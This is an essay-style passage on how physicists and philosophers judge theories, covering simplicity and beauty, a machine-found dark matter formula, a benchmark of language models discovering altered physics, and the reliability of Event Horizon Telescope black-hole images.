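
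Branahl thinks contextual simplicity has been a useful guide, and statistics also gives reasons to prefer theories with few adjustable parameters. He sees much less reason to trust idealised simplicity. Better theories have often needed more objects and harder mathematics. For example, physicists once pictured the proton as a single point-like particle and now describe it as three quarks in a changing sea of other quarks and gluons.

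Even contextual simplicity is hard to apply to theories beyond the Standard Model. Supersymmetry adds a single principle but roughly doubles the number of particles and has up to 105 free parameters. Minimal models add as few particles as possible but rest on less appealing principles. Physicists can call either approach simpler, depending on whether they count principles or particles. Branahl's main conclusion is that the meaning of simplicity changes over time, so it can't be a reliable guide to truth.

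His title overstates the evidence, though. He says himself that the minimal models have had no experimental support either. If neither beautiful nor plain theories have succeeded at the LHC, comparing them can't show which kind is more likely to be true. The searches do show that even a very beautiful theory can lead its supporters to expect particles that experiments don't find.

### Replies in defence of physicists

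Naturalness depends on an assumption about probability that no experiment has tested, even if it is defended as a calculation that has little to do with taste. Hossenfelder argues in *Screams for Explanation* (2021) that nobody can call a value improbable without knowing how probable the alternatives were. If every value of the squared Higgs mass up to 10³⁶ GeV² is equally likely, the chance that it is 10⁴ GeV² or less is one in 10³². If instead every factor of ten between 1 and 10³⁶ GeV² is equally likely, the chance is 4 in 36, or about 11%.

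Defenders of naturalness can reply that the second assumption is strange for a number that results from a near-cancellation. To make small results so common, the starting value would have to be especially likely to fall in exactly the region that cancels the corrections, and this would itself need explaining. That seems a good reason to look for a mechanism, but a weaker reason to expect one at the LHC, because superpartners at 10,000 GeV would still remove 28 of the 32 digits of coincidence. Whether the remaining four digits are too many is partly a matter of taste.

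Another reply is that beauty only guides physicists in choosing which ideas to pursue, and experiments decide which to accept. This is largely how they treated supersymmetry. They never added it to the Standard Model, and they reported every failed search. Dirac would have wanted a larger role for beauty, but this one is much easier to defend. The reply does not fully answer Hossenfelder, who also objects to how physicists spend their time. Choosing ideas by taste does little harm when tests are quick and cheap, but testing supersymmetry at the LHC has taken more than fifteen years. Sekmen notes that the CMS team organised its searches by what a detector might record rather than by any one theory, which partly protects them against a shared mistake in taste.

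The philosopher Cain Todd suspects that many of these judgements are not aesthetic, and that scientists who call a theory beautiful may mostly mean that it explains a lot and has good support. Dirac's praise of general relativity fits this suspicion, since the remarks McAllister quotes date from 1980, about sixty years after solar eclipse observations supported the theory. If "beautiful" partly means "well supported", anyone who counts beauty as extra evidence is counting the same observations twice. But Todd's suspicion does not fit every case. Dirac called quantum electrodynamics ugly while granting that it agreed with experiment, and physicists called supersymmetry beautiful when it had no experimental support.

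*Beauty Leads to Truth* (Fu, 2025) defends the old slogan in its title by equating ugliness with inconsistency. The slogan then means only that inconsistent theories cannot be true. This is a much safer rule, but it can't help anyone choose between two consistent theories.

### Results from unfamiliar sources

If McAllister is right, a physicist's taste reflects theories that people thought of and could test. It may be a poor guide to the output of a search program, which considers different candidates and may work on problems where earlier successes offer little help. This is no reason to assume that a program's ugly results are better. To learn how much beauty or ugliness should count, physicists would have to compare their judgements of a program's results with how those results did in tests.

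A program can also remove any value beauty had as evidence. Suppose 60% of the true theories people propose look beautiful and 20% of the false ones do, which gives beauty a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose a program simplifies every candidate before showing it to anyone, as THESEUS does with its graphs, and that 90% of its true theories and 90% of its false ones then look beautiful. The ratio falls to 1. A language model could have the same effect without deliberately simplifying anything, because it learns from papers written by people who share these tastes and may imitate the look of a successful theory whether or not the theory is true.

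## A machine-found dark matter formula and the case for simplicity

People may prefer simple theories partly out of taste, but there is also a statistical reason to prefer formulas with few adjustable numbers. The strength of that reason depends on the problem, and a formula that a program found in 2020 is a good test case.

The formula concerns dark matter, which gives off no light and makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. It gathers in clumps called haloes, and galaxies form inside them. Cosmologists want to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the other haloes nearby. They express this as the overdensity,

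δ = (density at the halo − average density) / average density,

so a halo with δ = 1 sits in a region twice as dense as average. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, worked with one simulated universe of 215,854 haloes. The simulation gave them every halo's mass, position and speed, and also the correct value of δ.

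### From a neural network to a formula

Ordinary regression starts with a formula someone has chosen, such as a straight line, and adjusts the numbers in it. Symbolic regression varies the formula as well. The program builds expressions at random from variables, numbers and operations such as + and ×, keeps those that fit the data well, and alters and combines them to make new ones.

The difficulty is the number of candidates. If the answer combines two unknown functions, and the search has to consider a billion expressions for each, there are 10¹⁸ possible combinations.

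Cranmer and colleagues got around this by training a neural network first. One part of the network turns each pair of nearby haloes into 100 numbers, which the team calls a message. The network adds up the messages to each halo, and another part uses the totals and the halo's own properties to predict δ. Once the network is trained, symbolic regression can fit a formula to each part separately, which leaves two billion candidates to search instead of 10¹⁸.

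A message of 100 numbers would still be hard to interpret, so the team penalised large messages during training. For dark matter, only one of the 100 numbers varied noticeably, which meant the network had reduced each neighbour's influence to a single number.

The team had tried the same penalty on eight simulated systems whose force laws they knew, including springs and gravity, and recovered the law in six. Networks with unrestricted messages predicted the motion nearly as well, but the team could not recover any of the laws from them.

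The search program reports the best formula it has found at each length. Length here is a count of variables, numbers and operations, with complicated operations such as logarithms counting as three. To choose among the formulas, the team gave each one a score:

score = ln(error of the next shorter formula / error of this formula) / (added length)

The table applies this to part of the output for particles in two dimensions that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between two particles. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical parts of that distance, and m is the other particle's mass.

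| Formula for the message | Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −34.8Δx / r² | 8 | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| −15.6mΔx / r² | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| (Δy − 15.6mΔx) / r² | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5mΔx) / r² | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| (4.59mΔy − 15.5mΔx) / r² | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| (4.55mΔy − 15.5mΔx) / r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The formula of length 16 ranks first, and it has the form of the true law. The next formula adds a constant that hardly reduces the error.

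The rule can also pick a formula that is too simple. For an inverse-square force, the top score calculated from the published errors, 0.44, goes to a formula that omits the Δx term. A longer formula that includes the term scores 0.42, although its error is only about a ninth as large. People sometimes overrule such scores. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), physicists used a similar score but chose a few of their equations mainly for accuracy.

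### The formula and its test

In the team's units, the formula for a halo of mass M is

δ ≈ −0.156 + e / (3.80 + 0.0809·M),

where e is the sum, over all neighbours, of

(0.438 + neighbour's mass) / (7.06 + (15.5 × distance)^20.3).

For comparison, the team wrote a formula by hand, using what cosmologists already knew:

δ ≈ −0.0376 + (0.0529 + 0.000927·M) × (total mass of the other haloes within 20 distance units).

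Twenty units is about 60 million light years. The hand-made formula had an average error of 0.121, and the machine-found one had an average error of 0.0882, which is 27% lower. The search also produced a similar formula that uses the haloes' speeds, which are easier to observe than their masses. Its error was 0.120, about the same as the hand-made formula's.

To test the formula on unfamiliar data, the team removed all haloes with δ above 1, about 20% of the total, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search returned a formula of the same form. The team then tested this formula and the new network on the excluded dense haloes.

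| | Error on the haloes used for fitting | Error on the unseen dense haloes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Machine-found formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only 10%. This is good evidence that, at least within this simulation, the formula captures something the network learned poorly or not at all. Cranmer and colleagues do not report how the hand-made formula did on the same test. They also fixed that formula's cut-off at 20 units, whereas the search could adjust how influence fades with distance, so part of the machine-found formula's advantage may come from a better choice of radius.

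The exponent of 20.3 makes this more plausible. At a certain distance, a neighbour counts half as much as it would at distance zero. If it were 10% closer, it would count about 89% as much as at distance zero, and if it were 10% farther away, only about 13%. The machine-found formula therefore also adds up the mass inside a sphere, but the sphere has a slightly soft edge. Nobody could have seen this in the network's weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason to want readable models that scientists can check whether their predictions depend on meaningful patterns or on artefacts.

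Other features are harder to explain. Around a heavy halo, the surroundings matter more in the hand-made formula but less in the machine-found one, which has the halo's own mass in the denominator. The 2020 paper left such differences to a later study. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and co-author of the paper, told Quanta Magazine that the equation describes the data very well but is "lacking the story about how you get there".

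*Ranking Prompt–Plateau Correlations in Gamma-Ray Bursts with Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that scientists found several physical laws as patterns in data before they understood where the laws came from. Johannes Kepler published his last law of planetary motion in 1619, and Isaac Newton explained it in 1687. In the meantime, astronomers could use Kepler's laws but had no theory they could use to predict where the laws would fail. Similarly, cosmologists know the dark matter formula's error in one simulated universe, but not whether the formula would hold in a universe with a different amount of matter.

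### What became of the formula and the method

The 2020 paper, whose first author was Miles Cranmer, called the formula a new law. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), which he co-wrote, uses the more modest term "empirical formula".

The method has had more influence than the formula. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program for symbolic regression that physicists now use widely. In *A universal equation to predict Ωₘ from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) used PySR in the same two-step way to estimate how much of the universe's energy is in matter. On simulated haloes, their network was off by about 6.4% on average, and the equations extracted from it by 6.7%.

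The network failed on simulated galaxies. The equations worked after the team readjusted one constant. Their average error was about 9.4%, excluding catalogues with unusual numbers of galaxies. The comparison is biased towards the equations, because nobody readjusted the network. The team also fitted the constant separately to each set of simulations, for which they knew the right answer, and nobody knows that answer for the real universe. Still, a short formula has the advantage that a person can find the one number that needs changing.

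Shao and colleagues also improved the equations by hand. The search had returned expressions containing the separate speeds of two haloes, and the team rewrote them to depend only on the difference between them. This made the equations simpler and more accurate.

### Why few parameters can be evidence

According to *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025), compact equations are more likely to reflect true relationships than to overfit, that is, to match chance errors in the data.

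Suppose the right formula has three adjustable parameters and the random errors in the data have an average square of 1. When fitted to 100 data points, the formula will typically have a mean squared error of about 0.97. Adding five useless parameters will lower this to about 0.92, because they fit some of the noise. On new data the right formula does better, with an error of about 1.03 compared with 1.08 for the longer one. A slightly better fit to the original data is therefore not evidence that the extra parameters describe anything real.

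The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, puts a price on each parameter:

BIC = n·ln(mean squared error) + k·ln(n),

where n is the number of data points and k the number of parameters. The model with the lower score is better. Take a model with three parameters and an error of 1.00, and another with eight parameters and an error of 0.90:

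| Data points | 3 parameters, error 1.00 | 8 parameters, error 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 + 13.8 = 13.8 | −10.5 + 36.8 = 26.3 |
| 10,000 | 0 + 27.6 = 27.6 | −1,053.6 + 73.7 = −979.9 |

With 100 points the smaller model wins, and with 10,000 the larger one wins easily. The preference switches at about 265 points.

The penalty for extra parameters comes from probability theory. A model with an adjustable parameter is compatible with more possible results, so it gives each of them a lower probability. A hundred data points typically determine a parameter ten times as precisely as one point does, because precision grows with the square root of the number of points. Suppose the values considered plausible at the start are those that a single point would allow. After 100 points, only about a tenth of them still fit, so the parameter has made the observed data about ten times less probable.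 Five extra parameters make the data 100,000 times less probable, while the larger model's better fit makes the data about 194 times more probable, so the likelihood ratio is about 515 in favour of the smaller model.

The machine-found dark matter formula has seven parameters, four more than the hand-made one. With 215,854 haloes, the extra parameters raise the BIC by about 49, but the better fit lowers it by more than 130,000 if the squared errors fell in the same proportion as the average errors. Neighbouring haloes are not independent data points, but even 100 independent ones would be enough to favour the longer formula, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its advantage. However, the BIC assumes that new haloes will resemble the old ones, so the test on the dense haloes is better evidence of how far the formula can be trusted elsewhere.

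When data are poor, a preference for simplicity can select the wrong formula. In *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing*, Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2026) tested a formula search on artificial galaxy clusters built with NFW, a standard density formula. The search ranks formulas by how short a description of the data each one gives, counting both the formula and its errors. With measurement errors of about 5%, it recovered NFW. With errors typical of current surveys, it ranked simpler formulas higher, although NFW usually stayed in the top ten. When the team searched real data on 149 clusters, several formulas outranked NFW. Those formulas may describe clusters better, but the artificial test shows that noise alone can lower the correct formula's rank.

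### Sober's demand for a specific reason

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued, for example in *Let's Razor Ockham's Razor* (1990), that no general principle makes simpler theories more likely to be true. In his view, when scientists are right to prefer the simpler theory, it is because of something specific to the problem they are studying.

In evolutionary biology, one of Sober's main subjects, researchers often prefer to explain a trait shared by two species as having evolved once in a common ancestor rather than twice. As a rough illustration, suppose the trait has a 1% chance of arising in any one lineage. A single origin then has a probability of 1 in 100 and two separate origins 1 in 10,000, so the simpler explanation is favoured by 100 to 1. If the chance is 40%, the ratio is only 2.5 to 1. Biologists prefer a single origin because such changes are rare, so the preference is much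 weaker where they are common.

The choice of statistical criterion depends on the problem too. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, which aims at accurate prediction, adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter instead of ln(n). In the example with 100 data points, the three-parameter model then scores 6.0 and the eight-parameter model 5.5, so the larger model is slightly better by this criterion. Someone who only wants good forecasts could reasonably choose it, but the smaller model could still suit someone who wants the one more likely to be true.

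Cranmer and colleagues offer a general reason for trusting short formulas: mathematics describes the physical world well. Sober's argument suggests looking for a narrower reason. Gravity provides part of one, since it acts between pairs of objects and its effects add up, which makes a sum over neighbours a sensible form. But a halo's surroundings result from billions of years of collapse and merging, and nothing guarantees that a short formula can summarise them. The method's recovery of six force laws is little evidence that one can, because people chose those laws for the test and all of them were short.

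### Simplicity depends on the variables

A circle of radius 1 has the equation x² + y² = 1 if one measures across and up from the centre, and r = 1 if one measures the distance from the centre. The length of a formula therefore depends on the variables used, and anyone who claims that a short formula is more likely to be true has to say in which variables it should be short.

The force-law search had this kind of help, because Cranmer and colleagues gave the program the distance r as a ready-made variable. Without it, the program would have had to write r·r (three symbols) as Δx·Δx + Δy·Δy (seven symbols).

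Dark matter haloes provide a more serious example. The NFW formula is short when written in terms of distance from the centre. Astronomers can also describe a halo by how much matter there is at each orbital energy, and for a steady, round halo with no preferred direction of motion, either description determines the other. In terms of energy, NFW becomes much more complicated. Botbol, Belokurov and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Analytic Distribution Function for Cosmological Dark Matter Haloes*, searched for formulas directly in terms of energy, using PySR and 30 simulated haloes. The simplest one that passed their tests was

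f ∝ ε^ν / (1 − ε)^μ,

where ε is how tightly the matter is bound, as a share of the maximum, and ν and μ are constants. It agrees closely with NFW over the main body of a halo. Two formulas can thus describe nearly the same haloes, with one simpler in terms of distance and the other simpler in terms of energy.

A program that chooses its own variables may choose ones that nobody recognises. Columbia Engineering (2022) describes a system that analysed videos of moving objects to find the smallest set of variables that would predict what happened next. One video showed a double pendulum, which has four variables: the angle and the angular speed of each arm. The system estimated the number at 4.7. The researchers examined four variables that it had found. Two roughly matched the angles, but the other two didn't closely match any of the speeds, energies or combinations of these that the researchers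 tried, although the system's predictions were good.

Each time they restarted the system, it found different variables but the same number of them. A law that is short in one run's variables could be very long in another's. But the number stayed the same, so at least that part of a physical system's simplicity does not depend on how one describes it. The press release correctly concludes that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. But the system was searching for variables that predict well, not ones that make the laws short, so its results do not show that the unfamiliar variables would serve a physicist as well as angles and speeds do.

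Tan and colleagues warn that symbolic regression assumes simple equations exist in the measured variables, which is often false in practice. They demonstrated a partial remedy on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a chaotic path with two lobes. They converted a path into data with many more dimensions, trained a network to learn a small set of variables from that data, and ran symbolic regression on those variables. The resulting equations differed from Lorenz's, partly because the network had mixed the original variables. When converted back to the original variables, their solutions still traced the two lobes, and the equations predicted 200 new paths better than the network did.

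Counting parameters instead of symbols avoids some of the problem. Rewriting a formula in new variables without changing its predictions may change its length, but not its error, its number of parameters or, therefore, its BIC. Counting parameters doesn't help decide which formulas to consider in the first place. A straight line in x and a straight line in the logarithm of x both have two parameters, so the only way to choose between them is by how well they fit the data. Parameter counts can also mislead. The curve y = sin(kx) has a single parameter, but with a large enough k it can pass arbitrarily close to almost any set of points between −1 and 1.

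Scientists can reply that they don't choose variables arbitrarily. Distance, mass and energy have worked in many other problems, which is a reason to expect short laws in terms of them. This is the kind of specific reason Sober asks for, but it is weaker in fields where nobody yet knows which variables matter.

### Scoring prediction and explanation separately

Kyle Cranmer complained about a formula that predicts well without an explanation. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models produce one without the other. The researchers built 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, such as forces that reverse direction periodically or fade unusually fast. In each world, a model had up to 16 rounds to release particles, track where they went and revise its hypotheses. It then submitted a program to predict motion, along with a short written explanation.

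The researchers scored the program by its error on new particles, relative to how much the particles moved. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the explanation against a human-written rubric. A model passed a world if its prediction error was below 0.1 and its explanation scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Model | Prediction error | Explanation score | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
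|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.7 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 predicted clearly better than Claude Opus 4.7 but did not explain better. Their explanation scores differ by less than the margin of error, so we can't conclude from these figures that Opus explained better either. The contrast is clearer between the two weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted worse than gpt-oss-20b but explained better, and both differences exceed the margins of error.

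GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations improved little after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that the model settles on a law early and then refines the numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 improved at both prediction and explanation up to the sixteenth round.

A correct explanation did not guarantee good predictions either. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 found the right law in four of five attempts but failed a test in which a particle flew straight through the centre, where the force becomes infinite. One of its programs sent the particle far out of the scene. In five failed runs, Claude Opus 4.7 described the physics correctly but submitted code that didn't match its description.

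The explanation scores also have a weakness, because the same law can have more than one correct description. In one world the force came from a fractional Laplacian, an unusual version of the operator physicists use to calculate gravity. The model Qwen3.5 described it as an inverse-square force of strength 0.16. Its average prediction error was 0.0005, but the grader gave the explanation only 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional operator. In two dimensions, one version of that operator produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. If this world used that version, the model described the force correctly and lost marks only for its choice of description.

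The grader's complaint would be harder to dispute in another world, which contained ten invisible particles that pulled on everything else, as dark matter does. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 proposed hidden matter in any run. GPT-5.5 explained the motion in other ways, such as a general pull towards the centre. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could account for and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

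## Black hole images and trust in methods that cannot be followed

The researchers could mark down the language models that overlooked invisible particles because they had put the particles there and knew the answer. Astronomers who make an image of a black hole have no known answer to check it against. In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) Collaboration published the first image of a black hole, the one at the centre of the galaxy M87. It shows a ring of radio light, brighter on one side, around a dark middle. From Earth the ring looks about as wide as an orange on the Moon, and no other instrument had imaged a black hole on that scale.

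### Why the data do not fix one image

The EHT links radio telescopes around the world. Seven of them, at five sites from Hawaii to Spain, observed M87 on four days in April 2017. Each pair of telescopes measures a visibility, which describes how strongly one pattern of stripes is present in the image and where the stripes lie. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, gives the relation as

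V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy,

where I is the brightness at each point of the sky, and u and v are the distances between the two telescopes in two directions, counted in wavelengths. Telescopes that are farther apart measure finer stripes.

Anyone who knew V for every u and v could calculate the image exactly. But seven telescopes make only 21 pairs, and some are nearly duplicates because some telescopes share a site. The Earth's rotation adds measurements by changing the distances between telescopes as seen from M87, but most values of V remain unknown.

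A strip of four pixels, with brightnesses a, b, c and d, has the same problem. Suppose astronomers have measured that a + b + c + d = 8, that a = c and that b = d, but not how a compares with b. An even strip (2, 2, 2, 2), a strip with two bright spots (4, 0, 4, 0) and the strip (5, −1, 5, −1) all fit these measurements exactly. Ruling out negative brightness removes the last one. Preferring smooth images selects the first, which is wrong if the sky has two bright spots.

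Each telescope also adds an unknown error to the phase, which is the position of the stripes. Astronomers cancel these errors by adding the phases of three pairs of telescopes that form a triangle. If the telescopes' errors are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the errors in the three phases are e₁ − e₂, e₂ − e₃ and e₃ − e₁, which add up to zero. This loses some information, since 21 phases yield only 15 independent sums.

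### How the collaboration tested its image

Astronomers fill the gaps in two main ways. CLEAN, a method from 1974, builds the image out of bright points, adding them one after another, and then blurs the result. Regularised maximum likelihood searches for the image that minimises

(misfit with the data) + (penalties for unwanted features, such as roughness).

Both methods leave many choices to the user, who might steer the image towards what they expect to see. The collaboration therefore began by having four teams work separately for seven weeks, without discussing their images or even which data looked faulty. Two teams relied mainly on CLEAN and two on the other method. All four produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south, although one team's image contained more than twice as much light as any of the others. The rings differed in thickness and in how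 brightness varied around them. Separating the teams kept them from copying each other, but they all knew that general relativity predicts a ring.

The second stage relied less on judgement. The collaboration invented four sources (a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs) that would produce signals with the same main features as M87's. It simulated what the telescopes would have recorded from each, errors included, and ran three programs on the simulated data with a wide range of settings.

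| Program | Method | Settings tried | Settings that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 |
| eht-imaging | Regularised maximum likelihood | 37,500 | 1,572 |
| SMILI | Regularised maximum likelihood | 10,800 | 529 |

To pass, a setting had to fit the real M87 data on all four days and recover the invented sources, on average, with no more blurring than the telescope's own resolution would cause. DIFMAP's images tended not to fit the M87 data until the collaboration allowed for an extra 10% error in the data. The collaboration then imaged M87 with the setting from each program that had done best on the invented sources. All 12 images, one per program per day, show a ring.

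The best evidence that the procedure did not create the ring comes from a test in which the collaboration left out one invented shape at a time. When it chose the settings using only the ring, the crescent and the blobs, all three programs still reconstructed the disc as a disc.

*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019) reports that the ring is 42 ± 3 microarcseconds in diameter and that its middle is at least about ten times fainter than the ring. From the diameter, the collaboration calculated the black hole's mass as 6.5 billion suns. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. VI* (2019) reports that this agrees with earlier measurements based on the motion of stars but not with those based on the motion of gas. The earlier estimates ranged from 3.3 to 6.2 billion suns, so many possible results would have agreed with one of them. Still, the measurement from stars is a check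 that does not depend on the imaging programs.

The black hole at the centre of our galaxy, Sagittarius A*, was harder to image because its appearance changes within an hour. The collaboration used five separate teams this time. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the teams were not comfortable submitting a single image each, so the organisers let them submit three. Most of the later reconstructions show a ring, but one group of them does not. The collaboration trusts the ring but not the bright spots on it, because the spots move when the method or its settings change.

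### Reconstructions by machine learning

This kind of analysis is slow. The collaboration did not publish an image from its 2018 data until 2024, and planned extensions would observe for at least three months a year instead of about a week. Neural networks could do the work much faster, and Doboszewski and Elder ask whether astronomers could trust them. When they wrote in July 2026, the collaboration had not used machine learning for its official images, though affiliated researchers had published an image made with it.

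R2D2, a method for another radio observatory, the Very Large Array, passes a rough image through a series of neural networks. Each network looks at the current image and at whatever in the data the image does not yet explain, and produces a correction:

new image = old image + network(old image, unexplained remainder).

R2D2's networks learned from 20,000 images from medicine and optical astronomy. A second method, α-DPI, estimates features such as the ring's diameter. Its network generates many possible values, and a further step gives more weight to those that fit the telescope data. Doboszewski and Elder call both methods opaque because they use deep neural networks, whose computations nobody can follow in a reasonable time. With R2D2, a person can at least inspect the image after each correction.

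PRIMO, the third method, finds recurring patterns in 30,720 simulated pictures of black holes and combines them to match the data, without using a deep network. In 2023 Medeiros and colleagues used it to publish an image of the M87 ring twice as sharp as the earlier one. People can follow the algorithm, but Doboszewski and Elder argue that it can inherit opacity from the simulations, which model hot, magnetised gas falling towards a black hole.

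The collaboration had compared such simulations of Sagittarius A* with eleven observed properties, and none matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test in longer runs. The simulations may lack some physics, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the numerical methods may be at fault, and nobody can yet tell which. The problem is less serious for M87, because a clear class of simulations reproduces what astronomers see.

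Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can trust an opaque method without explaining it if its training examples cover a wide range of physical possibilities, its users keep track of possible biases, and they test it on sources that other methods have already studied. Meeting these conditions would be enough for monitoring M87 at current resolution. For anything new, the results should also agree with those of independent methods.

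PRIMO's finest details do not meet this last condition. No other method can check them, and the simulations assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the 2019 image. Medeiros and colleagues also published a version blurred to the telescope's own resolution, which fits the conditions better.

Doboszewski and Elder cite a search for asteroids in old Hubble images as an example of good practice. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on those found 2,487 more. Experts confirmed 1,701 of the new ones, or 68%, so the network deserves trust here only in combination with the experts who checked its output. Such checking is harder to arrange when no expert can recognise a right answer.

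### Computational reliabilism

The 2019 survey produced nearly a million images if each program ran every setting on the four invented sources and M87 for all four days. Nobody could have followed all those calculations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a justification for believing such results anyway. Under their view, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a computer simulation's results if it usually produces true ones. A single success is not enough. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a good one from an unreliable machine may have been luck.

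Goldman's reliabilism does not require anyone to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists do need reasons to believe it is, and that those reasons must themselves come from reliable sources. They admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

They list four sources of reliability, the first of which combines verification and validation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, widens the account from simulations to algorithms in general and adds fit with established science and scrutiny by the community. The telescope teams did something that matches each of them:

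| Indicator of reliability | What the EHT teams did |
|---|---|
| Verification: the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics | Compared their simulated telescope data with the output of a second, differently built simulator |
| Validation: results match the real world | Compared the telescope errors they inferred from M87 with those from a quasar observed on the same nights |
| Robustness: different models give the same result | Compared four teams, two methods and three programs |
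| A history of successes and failures | Used CLEAN, which had decades of use behind it, and held practice rounds on invented data before 2017 |
| Expert knowledge | Let each team use its own judgement at first, then relied on it less |
| Fit with established science | Compared the ring with the prediction of general relativity |
| Scrutiny by the community | Released data and software, which other researchers have used to reanalyse the image |

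The tests on invented sources fall between verification and validation. They have known answers, but those answers are not real objects.

Durán added the last two indicators partly because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1, where guessing would score 0.5. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original score was not due to chance. But this test could not show whether the network had learned to detect criminality or some other difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network has no information about.

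This verdict is sensible, but it makes the theory more demanding. If a reliable process were just one with a high rate of success, the face classifier's results on its test photographs would make it reliable. Durán answers that reliability is a tendency to succeed, not just a record of success. A result's fit with other knowledge then matters because it helps scientists judge whether past success will continue.

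### Where the justification is weakest

A method's success on test cases supports trusting it only on similar cases. The four invented sources were all at most about 70 microarcseconds across, had no details finer than 10 microarcseconds, and gave off the same total amount of light. M87 might have been larger, but the collaboration pointed out that a larger bright source would have left variations in the data that a narrow image could not fit. It also tested the programs on a simulated black hole with finer details. These are good answers because each addresses a particular way in which M87 might differ from the test sources.

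Other methods have failed when conditions changed. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate, to within about 10%, how much matter a simulated universe contained. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and its opacity made it hard to find out why. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He says that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but that only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

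Agreement between methods can also be weaker evidence than it seems, as when simulators share a mistake. Durán and Formanek follow the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who holds that robustness requires models with different structures, not just different settings. By that standard, the 49,308 settings in the EHT survey matter much less than the difference between CLEAN and regularised maximum likelihood. Yet all three programs that implemented these two methods confined the image to a patch of sky no more than 128 microarcseconds across. The people who wrote the CLEAN script also used the ring from the first stage to decide where the program should look for light, so the second stage was not fully independent of the first.

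One of Durán and Formanek's examples has the same weakness. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, and Durán and Formanek take this agreement as good reason to believe the timing. But both simulations started from the same conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have shifted both peaks together. A reliabilist can reply that scientists should look for such shared sources of error and test them. The EHT Collaboration did some of this by examining how the image depended on each telescope site.

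Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, objected that an algorithm may be right almost every time and still make an occasional error so gross that people should stop regarding it as reliable. Suppose an imaging program turns a disc into a ring once in every 1,000 sources. A test on 100 sources would have about a 90% chance of missing the error. People who can't follow the program also wouldn't know which sources to worry about.

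Durán's reply, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, sets out conditions meant to prevent such errors. Microscopes and human experts also produce rare gross errors, and scientists manage by checking important results with a second method. That seems enough for M87, which several teams could study for two years. It would be less reassuring if an automatic system produced thousands of images a year and only a few were checked.

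Some of the disagreement may be about what the theory should do. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, separates its aims into dealing with opacity, justifying beliefs about results, and reassuring people that trust is possible. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) offers a cautious version of the theory, in which reliability gives people reasons to use a system's outputs when they act and deliberate, but later evidence can defeat those reasons. This version is easier to defend, and it fits how the collaboration treated the bright spots on Sagittarius A*.

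### Transparency and control

The philosopher Kathleen Creel thinks scientists are right to want more than a reliable instrument. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) argues that opacity makes it harder to explain results and to detect artefacts, which are features produced by the method rather than the object. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. The first is knowing the algorithm, for example that CLEAN adds one bright point after another. The second is knowing how the code implements the algorithm, which anyone can check for eht-imaging because its code is public. The third is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular computer with particular data. Creel thinks scientists should seek whichever kind helps with the task at hand.

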